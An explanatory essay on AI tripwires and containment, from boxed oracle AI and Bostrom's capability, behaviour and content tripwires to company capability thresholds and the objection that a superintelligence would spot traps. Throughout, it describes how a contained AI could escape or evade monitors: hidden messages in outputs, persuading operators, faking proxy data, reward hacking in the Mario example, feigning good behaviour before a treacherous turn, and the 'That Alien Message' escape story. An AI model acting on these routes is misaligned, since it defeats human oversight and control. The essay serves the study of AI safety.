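# Would a superintelligence see through any trap? Early arguments about AI tripwires, and the replies

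## Boxed AI and why its designers wanted alarms

An AI tripwire is a mechanism that tests or monitors an artificial intelligence system, possibly without the system's knowledge, and pauses it or shuts it down if there are signs of danger. The idea comes from a small literature of the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s about hypothetical systems far more intelligent than the people running them. Those people would keep such a system in a "box", roughly a computer with almost no connection to the outside, while they worked out whether to trust it. The tripwire was an alarm on the box, and some of the writers who wanted the alarm also suspected that a sufficiently intelligent system would find it.

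The boxed AI they had in mind was a *superintelligence*, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify, because it played superhuman chess but could do nothing else. A superintelligence also differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) defines as the ability to perform at a human-comparable level at most cognitive tasks. The difference is central to much of the argument about tripwires, because an alarm that would catch an AGI might be useless against a superintelligence.

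Writers on the subject freely say that such a system "wants" things. The word is shorthand for the outcomes the system's choices tend to bring about, and it need not imply feelings.

### Oracles and boxes

Designers can make a powerful machine less alarming by giving it less to do. An *oracle AI* only answers questions. *Boxing* means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a few chosen channels. Boxing suits an oracle better than a robot because an oracle can do its job through a keyboard and a screen.

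In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler later proposed surrounding such machines with rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine the results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described Drexler's scheme as Good's machine "with a dose of caution".

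A question-answering AI, or oracle, would be safer than one that acts directly, mostly because a person decides whether to act on its answers. A machine that trades shares or drives a truck changes the world before its owners find out what it has done. An oracle's answer has no effect until somebody reads it, believes it and acts on it, and that person can also refuse, ask for a second opinion or wait before deciding.

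Answers are also easy to ration. A yes or a no carries one bit of information, so twenty of them can distinguish about a million messages (2^20 = 1,048,576). That is equivalent to choosing two words from a vocabulary of a thousand, and it is hard to persuade anyone to do anything with such a short message.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that an oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". A closely related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, identifies the people involved as the weak point. They can fall into traps, give way to social engineering (an attack on the staff rather than the machine), or come to depend on the oracle.

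### What gets through the wall

Designers could easily build a perfect box by sealing the computer in concrete and never looking at it, but the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that such a box would be pointless. A useful machine must have some effect on people, if only because they observe it, and whatever they observe can influence them. Chalmers imagined raising early AIs inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He concluded that designers would have to stop information from leaking in as well as out, because a system that had read human texts could model its observers and behave in ways that led them to release it.

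Vinge had made a related point about speed seventeen years earlier. He argued that if you were locked in your house, with only a thin data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you could within a few years come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Five years of your plotting would take less than three minutes of the masters' time. This was the milder case, in which a human mind simply runs faster. A mind of a better kind would be harder still to imagine. Vinge compared the difference to that between a dog and a human, since a sped-up dog's mind might never reach one human insight, even in a thousand years.

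The thought experiment assumes that you already know what jailers are like and how doors work. Babcock and colleagues present both sides of a disagreement about how much a boxed system could learn about its keepers from limited information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, speculated that a superintelligent mind could work out much about the world from a very small amount of data. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, held that knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation. If George is right, a box that keeps information from the system is far more useful than Vinge allowed. But someone has to withhold that information deliberately, and a system trained on human writing has already received much of it.

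Narrow channels can leak too. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, note that a system asked for pictures could hide messages in them, or code that exploits a flaw in the software that processes them. It could also signal to the outside by adjusting its computation so that the hardware gives off radio interference. They think that limiting the output to a few multiple-choice answers would stop the system from persuading people to release it, but would also make it much less useful.

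The system doesn't need a grudge to escape either, because pursuing the goal it was trained on can be enough. The example in the 2016 paper is an AGI trained to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs that let them run arbitrary code inside the game, which the AGI could use to set the score to the largest number its four bytes will hold, 2^31 − 1, or about 2.1 billion. If the software around the game copies the score into a wider number before passing it to the AGI, the AGI could get a much higher score by breaking out of the game and into the machine hosting it. By then it has escaped twice, each time for a vastly larger reward, and is running code on a server from which it might discover the internet and other games of Mario whose scores it could raise.

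### What an alarm adds

Containment could fail in practice as well as in principle. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of known software flaws for the common products that run untrusted programs in isolation. Every major product they checked had had a critical vulnerability discovered in the previous two years. Disconnecting the machine from the network doesn't solve the problem, because an AI running on it can still tamper with the tests and the monitoring.

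A box alone doesn't alert anyone when it fails, which is the main reason for adding an alarm. An AI that can keep trying to escape unobserved will eventually succeed, however strong the box is. An alarm exposes failed attempts, so they have consequences for the AI.

Some invented numbers show how much an alarm can help. Suppose each escape attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and an alarm catches each failed attempt with probability d, after which the operators shut the system down for good. If the system keeps trying, the chance that it ever gets out is p / (p + (1 − p)d). With p at 1% and no alarm, it is certain to escape eventually. An alarm that catches only half of the failures cuts that chance to about 2%. But with p at 90%, the same alarm still leaves about a 95% chance of escape. The alarm therefore helps much less against a system that rarely fails, as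 a superintelligence may.

Babcock and colleagues make the favourable half of this argument without algebra. They write that intrusion detection penalises an AI's failed attempts to break out and prevents it from keeping its progress over time.

Speed is a reason to make the alarm automatic. If Vinge's ratio were anywhere near right, the events in the logs would be long past for the AI by the time a guard read them.

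Babcock and colleagues wanted the box as a place to run tests. They expected that an AGI that knows about a test will probably want to pass it, even if the test is for a property it lacks. Examiners would therefore learn little from a test the system knew about. They might learn more from a hidden check, or from one that reads the system's internal state instead of its answers. Babcock and colleagues also point out in their 2016 paper that the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. An alarm does not solve this problem, but it may cut an unsafe test short.

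Shutting the system down, the natural response to an alarm, could be morally wrong. Chalmers worried that if the systems in his simulated world were conscious, switching off the simulation would be a form of genocide. He preferred to leave suspect systems in isolation and slow their clocks while people thought about what to do. A tripwire that pauses the system without deleting it would address his worry.

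### Where alarms sit among the methods of control

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom sort the ways of managing an oracle into capability control, motivational control, and checks and balances. Capability control limits what the system can do. Motivational control, which Bostrom later called motivation selection, shapes its goals. Checks and balances use one part of the arrangement to watch another. In an example from Bostrom's later work, designers build several slightly different oracles and let people see an answer only if all of them agree.

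A tripwire combines a check with a limit on capabilities. It only monitors the AI until it fires, then removes all of the AI's capabilities at once. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists tripwires as a form of capability control, along with boxing, incentives and stunting. The four methods are easy to confuse, but applying each to a boxed oracle that might try to reach the internet shows how they differ.

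A wall prevents the system from doing something, whether or not anyone is watching. For example, designers can keep it off a network by leaving out the cable. With an incentive, they leave the cable in place but offer the system a reward, perhaps more computing time, for not using it. This works only if the system knows of the offer, believes it and cares about it. Stunting makes the system weaker, through slower hardware, less memory or no books about networks, in the hope that it will not be able to use a cable if it finds one.

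A tripwire might be a socket that looks live but is wired to the power switch. It doesn't stop the system from trying to use the socket, and it doesn't reduce the system's capabilities before it fires. The system doesn't need to know the tripwire exists, and many versions work better if it doesn't.

The socket also gives operators evidence about whether the system would use an internet connection, which they can't get if they remove the cable. But it cuts the power only after the system has begun the forbidden act. If the first second of internet access is enough to do the damage, cutting the power in the next second is too late, and the operators should have kept the system disconnected.

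Tripwires appealed to designers partly because they interfere little with a system's performance. Vinge thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly inferior to an unrestricted one, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous machines. His objection applies at least as strongly to stunting, but hardly at all to a tripwire that never fires. Tripwires are harder to distinguish from incentives, because operators who announce a tripwire are also making a threat, and a system that avoids it for fear of shutdown is responding to an incentive.

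Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy did not expect capability control to last. Their guidelines present containment as a tool for developing systems with two more durable safety properties. One is value learning, in which the system learns what people value and furthers it. The other is corrigibility, in which the system helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. Containment and value learning conflict, however. Babcock and colleagues observe that a system can learn human values only from information about human preferences, and that the same information would help it manipulate people.

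### The main texts in order

Over about twenty-five years the discussion moved from whether a box could hold at all to what software a box would need.

- 1993: Vinge, in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March, called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and supplied the image of the slow-thinking masters.
- 2001 to 2002: Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* put the emphasis on designing a system's goals, and his AI-box role-plays, in which he took the part of the AI, ended with people in the part of gatekeeper letting him out despite a monetary incentive to refuse.
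- 2010: Chalmers described the ideal of a "leakproof" singularity, judged it unattainable, and defended imperfect versions for early systems.
- 2012: Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed the oracle as a case of its own and sorted the methods of controlling it.
- 2012: Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took Chalmers's problem into computer science, defined it as the AI confinement problem, and proposed a protocol that might delay the harm while people benefited from the machine.
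- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave tripwires a heading of their own among the methods of capability control.
- 2016: Babcock and colleagues turned containment into a list of software requirements, one of which is that the system should be unable to remove its tripwires or inspect them in detail. They also graded containment as light, medium or heavy by what it costs the developers.
- 2017: the guidelines by the same three authors divided tripwires into those that read the contents of a system's thoughts or plans and those that watch only how its program runs.

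## How capability, behaviour and content tripwires were meant to work

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sorts tripwires by what they monitor. A capability tripwire (Bostrom's word is "ability") goes off when a system becomes too skilled or improves too quickly. A behaviour tripwire goes off when the system does something forbidden, and a content tripwire goes off when something suspicious happens inside it, such as a change in its goals. The response is much the same in each case. The mechanism pauses or shuts down the system, and the programmers study recordings of what it was doing, then change its code or surroundings before restarting it. If the fault is serious enough, they can abandon the project.

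Bostrom recommended that designers write down how they expect the system to work, then set tripwires that go off if it violates any of those expectations. For example, designers who expect an oracle to have no interest in the internet would watch for attempts to go online. An alarm would mean that the designers had misunderstood their system, even if the act that set it off was harmless.

Bostrom doubted that any tripwire could contain a full superintelligence. A tripwire can also fail against a system that doesn't know about it, for reasons that depend on what the tripwire monitors.

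### Capability tripwires

A capability tripwire automatically tests an AI's skill in various domains at frequent intervals, and slows or pauses the AI if its scores approach a dangerous level or rise unexpectedly fast. This gives the programmers time to watch the AI more closely, even if it has done nothing wrong.

Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would be reasonable to test for: improving AI itself, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economically productive work. Babcock and colleagues used the list in their 2017 guidelines and matched several of the skills to escape routes. An AGI that is good at strategy and hacking might plan an escape through software flaws, and one that is good at social manipulation might manipulate the staff. A sudden jump in a boxed system's hacking score should therefore worry its operators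 much more than a jump in its chess rating.

The rate of capability growth matters as well as the level because people disagree about how AI will develop. In a *soft takeoff*, capabilities grow gradually and developers can learn about them by experiment. In a *hard takeoff*, capabilities grow very rapidly after some critical point, perhaps because the AI has become good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improvement helps it find the next. A reassuring test score could then be out of date within days.

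The faster the AI improves, the more often it has to be examined. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger zone begins at a score of 100 and the tripwire pauses the AI at 80. If the score doubles every T days, the AI crosses the gap in T × log₂(100/80) days, or about 0.32T. With a doubling time of ten days, that is a little over three days, so the AI could cross the gap between weekly exams. With a doubling time of one day, it is less than eight hours, and the exam may take longer. Pausing the AI at 50 would give the programmers a full doubling time, but they would have to stop work on a system with half the dangerous score.

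Designers could also stunt an AI, for instance by limiting its hardware. Bostrom thought this might control how fast an intermediate AI gains ability and let programmers test it at several levels short of superintelligence. Stunting therefore works well with capability tripwires.

Testing more often doesn't help to catch a capability that nobody tests for. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that the first system with human-level general intelligence might emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for a narrower range of tasks, and might run without the safeguards it needs. People building a program to play video games, for example, have little reason to test it for hacking. This is an argument for standard tests that need few resources and that developers run on every system, including those they consider harmless.

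A low score can also be misleading. The AI may fail a hacking test because the testers gave it the wrong tools or confusing instructions, then do much better when someone else gives it the right ones. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the AI can do, even if the AI isn't deceiving anyone.

The hardest part may be deciding where the danger zone begins. Bostrom's description of the tripwire doesn't specify where, and developers had to return to that question when they wrote capability thresholds into company policy in the 2020s.

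### Behaviour tripwires

Behaviour tripwires avoid this difficulty because they respond to particular acts. Bostrom suggested placing detectors around a boxed AI to intercept attempts to communicate by radio or to use parts of the computer that its designers had put off limits. Babcock and colleagues also wanted intrusion detection systems that would halt the AI and notify the developers if it escaped part of its containment or explored parts of its environment that it was designed to leave alone.

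They imagined the container as several layers built with different techniques, so that the AI could attack an outer layer only after breaking the inner ones. Ideally, the detectors would sit in the outer layers, where they would be harder for the AI to detect and get around. An alarm could then go off while some barriers were still standing.

Bostrom gave the example of an "Ethernet port of Eden", a network socket that looks live but is wired to a shutdown switch. If an AI designed not to want internet access tries to use the port, the programmers have a record of the attempt.

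The port is a *honeypot*, a tempting opportunity planted so that a system reveals itself by taking it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests other baits, such as extra computing resources, extra information or the answer the oracle is looking for, left somewhere it has been told not to go. Babcock and colleagues expected existing computer security research on honeypots to help in designing fake escape paths for AIs.

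A fake port lets the operators learn of an attempt to send a message before it can do any harm, because the message reaches nobody. A detector on a real channel, such as a radio detector, goes off after a transmission has begun, when part of the message may already have reached somebody.

But an AI might ignore an Ethernet port left as bait because it has no use for the internet yet, though it may need it later if given a harder problem. It may also not know what an Ethernet port is. Babcock and colleagues advise developers to keep manuals for the AI's own hardware and books on computer security away from it, since these would help it invent attacks. Withholding them also makes the AI less likely to recognise the port as either a trap or an opportunity, so a honeypot may be useless in a carefully contained system.

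The AI could also leave through a channel that has no detector, because designers can put detectors only on the channels they have thought of. Babcock and colleagues presume that some ways of getting a message out are still unknown.

An oracle's most worrying escape route is the output channel its designers built. If an answer persuades an operator to plug in a cable, no detector around the box goes off, because the AI only answered a question. In the container that Babcock and colleagues sketched in 2016, an AI that gains control through its outputs can bypass several layers without breaking them, so they considered such routes more critical to defend.

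Harmless acts can also trigger a detector. Ordinary programs often check what hardware is available, and an AI doing the same might touch the fake port without planning to use it. The designers could set the switch to trip only when the AI sends data, but then they'd have to decide how much data, and what kind, counts as an attempt to escape.

### Content tripwires

A content tripwire would ideally catch a dangerous plan before the AI acts on it. Bostrom's simplest example is a monitor on the AI's *final values*, the things it pursues for their own sake. Any change in how the AI represents those values would trigger an automatic shutdown and a review. The monitor might also look for unexpected patterns in the AI's use of resources or in its algorithms. More ambitiously, it could continuously compare the AI's beliefs, plans, subgoals and justifications with what the programmers expected.

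The most ambitious version is meant to detect deception. Bostrom proposed scanning the AI's thoughts for the moment when an unfriendly system first decides to hide its true intentions. He called this a vulnerable moment. The AI cannot disguise its plan to deceive before it has the plan, so a monitor that is already running has a chance to read the thought undisguised. After that, the AI may be careful about what it lets the monitor see.

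How hard it is to detect a change in an AI's final values depends on how the developers build the AI. Suppose it keeps those values in a single file. A monitor could compute a short numerical fingerprint of the file every second and shut the machine down if the fingerprint changed. This is routine programming, and it would work even if nobody understood the values in the file.

A neural network has no separate file that holds its goals. Whatever corresponds to them is spread across an enormous number of numerical weights, which change at every step of training. An alarm based on a fingerprint of the weights would therefore go off whenever the network learned anything. To avoid this, the monitor would have to distinguish changes that affect the network's goals from those that only improve a skill, such as its French, and that requires a good understanding of how the network works.

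In 2014, Bostrom warned that content monitoring might not be feasible for some neural networks, because they represent information holistically and in ways that need not match human concepts. He thought this might be a reason to avoid such designs. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are nevertheless neural networks, and researchers are still investigating how well anyone can monitor their internal workings.

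Even with perfect access to an AI's thoughts, developers would have to decide which ones are suspicious. An AI that reads detective novels, plays poker or advises a bank about fraud has to think about deception all the time. A monitor that reacts to the concept will go off constantly, so it has to detect only plans to deceive the developers that the AI intends to carry out. There may also be no single moment when such a plan begins. An AI might learn to leave out details that bore its operators, then ones that annoy them, then ones that would make them switch it off.

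Values that never change can also be dangerous, if they were wrong from the start. Babcock and colleagues imagined an AGI that plays Super Mario Brothers and, to get a higher score, breaks out of the game and then out of the machine's restrictions. This example is a good test of Bostrom's three kinds of tripwire. A monitor on the AGI's final values wouldn't trigger, because it wants a high score throughout. A monitor for deception probably wouldn't trigger either, since at first the AGI doesn't know that there are people to deceive. Its rising scores would please the developers, though a test of its hacking ability might catch it if they had thought to run one. Intrusion detection has the best chance of working, because the AGI has to run code on the host machine, where its code doesn't belong.

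### Reading thoughts or watching the program run

The Mario case is a reason to prefer alarms that don't require knowing what the AI is thinking. Babcock and colleagues also preferred them, for a more practical reason. They called a tripwire *semantic* if it refers to the contents of an AGI's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive the developers, and *technical* if it refers only to aspects of the program's execution that don't depend on the algorithm, such as the AGI modifying itself. Bostrom's content category covers both kinds, since it includes odd patterns of resource use as well as deceptive plans.

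A programmer needs detailed knowledge of an AI's algorithms and data structures to build a semantic tripwire. In 2017 nobody had developed most of the algorithms that real AGIs would use, so Babcock and colleagues thought it too early to design the specific contents of semantic tripwires. They advised researchers to concentrate on technical tripwires, and on where in the system to put tripwires of either kind.

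Their model for a semantic tripwire was the *assert* statement found in many programming languages. A programmer uses it to state something that should be true at a certain point, and the program stops if it is false. A payroll program might assert that no salary is negative. The corresponding statement in an AGI might be that none of its current plans involves giving the developers false information.

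An ordinary assert statement sits inside the program it checks. This is fine for ordinary software such as payroll, but an AGI that could read its own memory could study the statement and look for ways around it. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted to keep semantic tripwires out of the memory that the AI can read, and to put security boundaries inside the container so that the AI could neither disable its tripwires nor learn their details.

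Security engineers usually scorn designs that depend on keeping their workings secret. Babcock and colleagues replied that researchers control all the information a contained AGI learns from, so it should be easier to keep a secret from the AGI than from people attacking a product already in public use. The argument is much weaker for an AI trained on a large part of the internet, where people discuss tripwires.

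Technical tripwires are easier to specify. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues proposed a tool that would inspect a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) and check whether it was running any code not on an approved list. This would not require understanding the AI. The tool could catch an AI that had written itself a new module or smuggled in a program to attack the container.

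A tripwire that monitors an AI's code might not catch an AI that improves itself without new code. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's notes on capability control in Bostrom's book, a participant wrote that an AI with no access to its own code might still create a stronger intelligence in its data. A neural network does something like this whenever it learns, because its weights change while the program that runs them can stay the same. A tripwire on the code misses these changes, but one that monitors the weights instead would go off during ordinary training.

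### Watching the world through a proxy

None of these alarms works well against an oracle whose answers cause harm. The keepers asked for the answers and acted on them, so the harm appears outside the box, perhaps years later. One response is to measure something in the outside world.

*Thinking inside the box* discussed tying an oracle's motivation to proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for things too vague to put into code. No programmer knows how to code "do not damage human society", but a program can easily read a stock index, and many kinds of disaster would make the index fall. An oracle whose goals included a steady index would have a reason to withhold an answer that might cause a crash. This is motivational control, since the oracle has to care about the number. Operators could also connect the same number to a shutdown switch, which would have much the same weaknesses.

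Slow change is one of them. Suppose the limit allows the oracle to move the index by at most 2% in a day. An oracle that raises it by 0.1% a day stays well within the limit, but over 250 trading days it raises the index by about 28%. The designers could instead measure change from a fixed starting level, but ordinary economic growth would eventually break that limit on its own. Slow harm can also occur without the index falling. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle might become so important to the economy that people dare not turn it off, and share prices could keep rising while that happened.

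The oracle could also defeat the scheme by faking the index. The index reaches the oracle, or the shutdown switch, as a number in a data feed, so an oracle that gained control of the feed could report a calm market during a crash. The Mario-playing AGI does something similar when it writes an enormous number into the score field without playing any better.

Bostrom later suggested rewarding an AI with secret numerical keys that the designers generate before building it, so that it could not obtain the reward by tampering with its own reward signal. This makes forgery harder but does little about slow harm, because the operators will keep handing out the keys as long as they notice nothing wrong.

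### What people do when the alarm goes off

Bostrom stressed that the value of a tripwire depends critically on how the project reacts when it goes off. Even a tripwire that works perfectly adds no safety if impatient managers simply switch the system back on, or make a token change that prevents that particular alarm from going off on the next run.

If an AI tries the fake port, its programmers could spend three months finding out why it wanted a connection, or an afternoon adding a rule that forbids it to use that port. Either way, the AI probably won't try the port on the next run, but the rule leaves its interest in the internet unchanged.

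False alarms add to the temptation. Babcock and colleagues worried that developers might ignore or disable tripwires that seemed to be giving false positives, "to disastrous effect". Even a fairly good detector, one that checks the AI once a minute and gives a false alarm in one check out of a thousand, would give about 526 false alarms a year. If the AI makes one real attempt to escape in that year and the detector catches it, the real alarm is one of 527. If every alarm halts the work for an hour, the project loses about three weeks a year, nearly all of it to false alarms.

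Developers can reasonably distrust such a detector. They could make it less sensitive, and at one false alarm per million checks it would go off wrongly only about once every two years. But a less sensitive detector may also miss a real attempt.

In 2016 Babcock and colleagues asked for a container in which developers could rerun the AI on the same inputs, with extra instruments attached, and get the same result. A programmer could then replay the minutes before an alarm and look for the cause. They also wanted to keep log files and debugging information out of the AI's direct control, so that the programmer would see the computation that took place rather than what the AI chose to display.

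However, the records may themselves be a hazard. Bostrom pointed out that an AI can influence people through any trace of its workings that they see, including traces left after a shutdown. For example, it might malfunction in whatever way made its keepers most likely to turn it on again. Babcock and colleagues therefore suggested that tripwires might have to censor the details of what had happened. But whoever decides whether to restart the AI needs those details to tell a real alarm from a false one.

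For work on potentially human-level systems, the 2017 guidelines also list extra real-time supervision from outside, which the developers would test with varied drills. These drills can show whether the person on duty will really stop the machine, but they can do little to reduce the losses from leaving it off.

Pausing may be a serious disadvantage if others are building similar systems. *Superintelligence 13* notes that tripwires, like boxing and stunting, seem only to stall a superintelligence, so a less careful project could overtake the one that stopped. It also suggests, more hopefully, that a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its makers' goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. Either way, a tripwire is most valuable to a project that has something useful to do during the pause.

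### Capability thresholds in company policy

In the 2020s AI developers took up the capability tripwire in a less automatic form. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as one half of an *if-then commitment*. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay development or deployment if necessary. Karnofsky dates the first major discussion of such thresholds to late 2023. By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they intended to establish frameworks in a similar spirit.

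Unlike Bostrom's tripwires, these thresholds rely on company staff to run the tests and interpret the results, and crossing one calls for precautions rather than triggering an automatic pause. The precautions might be safeguards that users can't talk the model out of, or better protection against theft of its weights. The danger is often that someone with bad intentions will use an obedient model, which none of Bostrom's alarms for escape or deception would catch. Karnofsky did include rogue AI among the risks, and listed assurance against it as a precaution that nobody yet knew how to provide reliably.

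Karnofsky also proposed criteria for a good tripwire capability. It should have a plausible route to harm, require precautions that are difficult to prepare, and be described clearly enough to guide a test. It should also be a capability that might emerge fairly soon. The potential damage should be very high, meaning a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.

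On this basis Karnofsky put forward six candidates:

- advising a non-expert on how to produce and release a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a moderately resourced state program to deploy far more damaging weapons of this sort;
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective, for instance in votes changed per dollar;
- dramatically improving the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state program;
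- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities;
- automating or dramatically accelerating research and development on AI itself.

The last of these is close to Bostrom's alarm for rapid improvement. A model that could do AI research might shorten the time between capability levels, and a testing schedule designed for slower progress would then fail.

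The companies' own thresholds were vaguer. Google's 2024 framework referred to a model "significantly enabling" a non-expert to develop known biological threats, and OpenAI's referred to "meaningfully improved assistance". Two careful testers could disagree about whether a model had met either threshold. The tests were also much easier than the tasks they were meant to warn of. A model that can answer exam questions about biological weapons may still be far from able to guide an amateur through making one.

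Easy tests are useful while models fail them, because a model that can't answer the questions almost certainly can't guide the amateur. Once models pass, the tests no longer reassure developers, but they don't clearly show that a model is dangerous either. Karnofsky therefore proposed *limit evals*, the hardest tests of a capability that developers could run in principle. In one example, the model has to coach a beginner through every step of a harmless project that is as hard as making a chemical or biological weapon. Developers could then design easier-to-run tests of skills that the full task requires, and a model that failed those would very probably fail the limit eval too.

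A model that passed the limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, since success in a controlled test doesn't guarantee success in the world. But developers would have no harder practical test left to run. Karnofsky argued that they should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly. This errs on the side of caution, whereas the developer with 526 false alarms is tempted to do the opposite.

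In 2025 two companies released AI systems with stronger safeguards without being sure that the systems had crossed the capability thresholds that required them. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" safeguards, which are meant to prevent theft of the model's weights and misuse of the model for weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these safeguards, but could no longer rule it out. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, with added safeguards because it treated the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability.

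Anthropic later weakened the "then" part of its own if-then commitment. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. That month Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under that rule, development could continue even after a test correctly identified a dangerous capability, if a rival was close behind.

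## Why a much smarter system was expected to find the trap

All the problems described so far can defeat a tripwire even if the AI is unaware of it. The *see-through objection* is that a system much smarter than its overseers will foresee their traps, then avoid or disable them.

The best-known version is about honeypots. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers them important early in an oracle's development, for testing whether it will betray its makers, but "nearly completely useless" once it is superintelligent. It compares them to the Garden of Eden, where the apple is "only a worthwhile test while Adam and Eve are dumb". If they had been smarter than God, they would have avoided such an obvious trap. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom made the same comparison in *Thinking inside the box*.

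In Genesis, however, God tells Adam which tree to leave alone and what will happen if he doesn't, so Adam can see the danger without great intelligence, as long as he believes what he has heard. The objection is about intelligence, but it also depends heavily on information and patience.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the objection has five steps:

1. The system wants something that its overseers would stop it from getting.
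2. It infers that it has overseers and that they set traps.
3. It recognises a particular trap, or at least the kind of place where they would put one.
4. It can afford to leave the bait alone.
5. Later, it acts where there is no trap, or disables the trap first.

An AI doesn't need to be intelligent to want something forbidden. The Mario-playing AGI only wants a higher score, but its operators would still stop it from taking over a server to get one. If an AI wants nothing that its overseers would object to, the argument doesn't apply, and a trap will catch the AI only by accident.

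An AI mostly needs information to infer that it has overseers. A system trained on human writing has read about exams, prisons and police stings, and quite possibly about AI tripwires. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar point about watching how an AI behaves in a simulation that it takes for reality. They expected this to fail because the designers would already have given the AI enough information to know that people would try it. That knowledge doesn't tell the AI whether its own world is simulated, but an AI that merely suspects a simulation can behave well just in case.

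How much intelligence a system needs to recognise a trap depends on how well the trap is made and what the system already knows. Even a fairly unintelligent system may notice a crude trap, and a system that has read the plans doesn't have to work anything out. Great intelligence matters most when the trap is well made and the system has little information about it.

Leaving the bait alone takes patience, which depends more on a system's goals than on its intelligence. Suppose an AI values an outcome 1% less for each day of delay. Escaping in a year is then worth less than 3% as much to it as escaping today, so it may take a doubtful chance now, however clever it is. An AI that doesn't mind delay loses nothing by waiting.

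Bostrom suggested making an AI impatient. It would get 99% of the satisfaction it could ever have from its first reward, 99% of what remained from its second, and so on. Such an AI would have little reason to risk its next reward on an escape planned years ahead, but bait that seemed to offer that reward immediately might tempt it more.

Waiting also makes sense only if the AI, or something that shares its goals, will still exist when a better chance comes. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests resetting an oracle after each run, which prevents certain long-term plans. An oracle that will be reset gains nothing by waiting unless it cares what later copies achieve.

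Finally, the AI needs a real opportunity. Bostrom called good behaviour followed by defection a *treacherous turn*, which can't happen if the box has no way out and nobody opens it. An AI that means to disable the trap instead has to be good at hacking or at persuading people. The evidence for persuasion in the early papers was Yudkowsky's role-plays, in which he played an AI asking a human gatekeeper to release it. He persuaded three gatekeepers out of five, and the reward for refusing was $10. The stakes of a real release would be much higher, but a much smarter system could also be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

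### Learning from scraps

If finding a trap depends so heavily on information, designers could try to withhold it. Bostrom thought it imprudent to rely on this against a superintelligence. He imagined an AI without sensors whose memory contains only facts about peptide chemistry. A shrewd AI could use what the database includes and omits to infer things about the state of human science, the instruments chemists use, and the brains and societies that produced both. Even with no database, it could look for its makers' design choices in its own source code and circuits.

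Bostrom went further and suggested that an AI could perhaps start from possible laws of physics and work out what planets, life and societies they would produce. It could then consider how those societies would try to control an AI and how to defeat their methods. Such an AI would have reached the second step of the objection without reading anything about human beings.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives a more technical reason for doubting that designers can keep information from an AI. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. An ideal learner could start by giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, then discard those that the data contradict. No computer can do this exactly, but a superintelligence would come closer than people can. People therefore can't measure how much each question reveals to it,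 and may reveal information without ever finding out.

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) tells a story in which humanity is the AI in the box. The average IQ is 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one per second, each becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. They stop after about a month and a half, having transmitted 4,194,304 bits.

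The bits form a grid. After years of work, people are left with two theories. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a pattern that evolves by simple rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives. It is consistent with small movements in the five-dimensional space, and its first 128 bits rule out the leading automaton theories. The third grid leads people to correct their physics, and by the fifth, the pictures look almost exactly as expected.

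Millennia later, people realise that the aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock", and conclude that the aliens aren't very bright. They pretend to be stupid too, so that the aliens won't notice their mistake. Eventually they talk the aliens into giving them internet access, break into some computers, and trick someone into mixing the contents of a few vials. The mixture produces the first of several generations of tiny machines, and humanity gets out of the box without the aliens ever suspecting anything.

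Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

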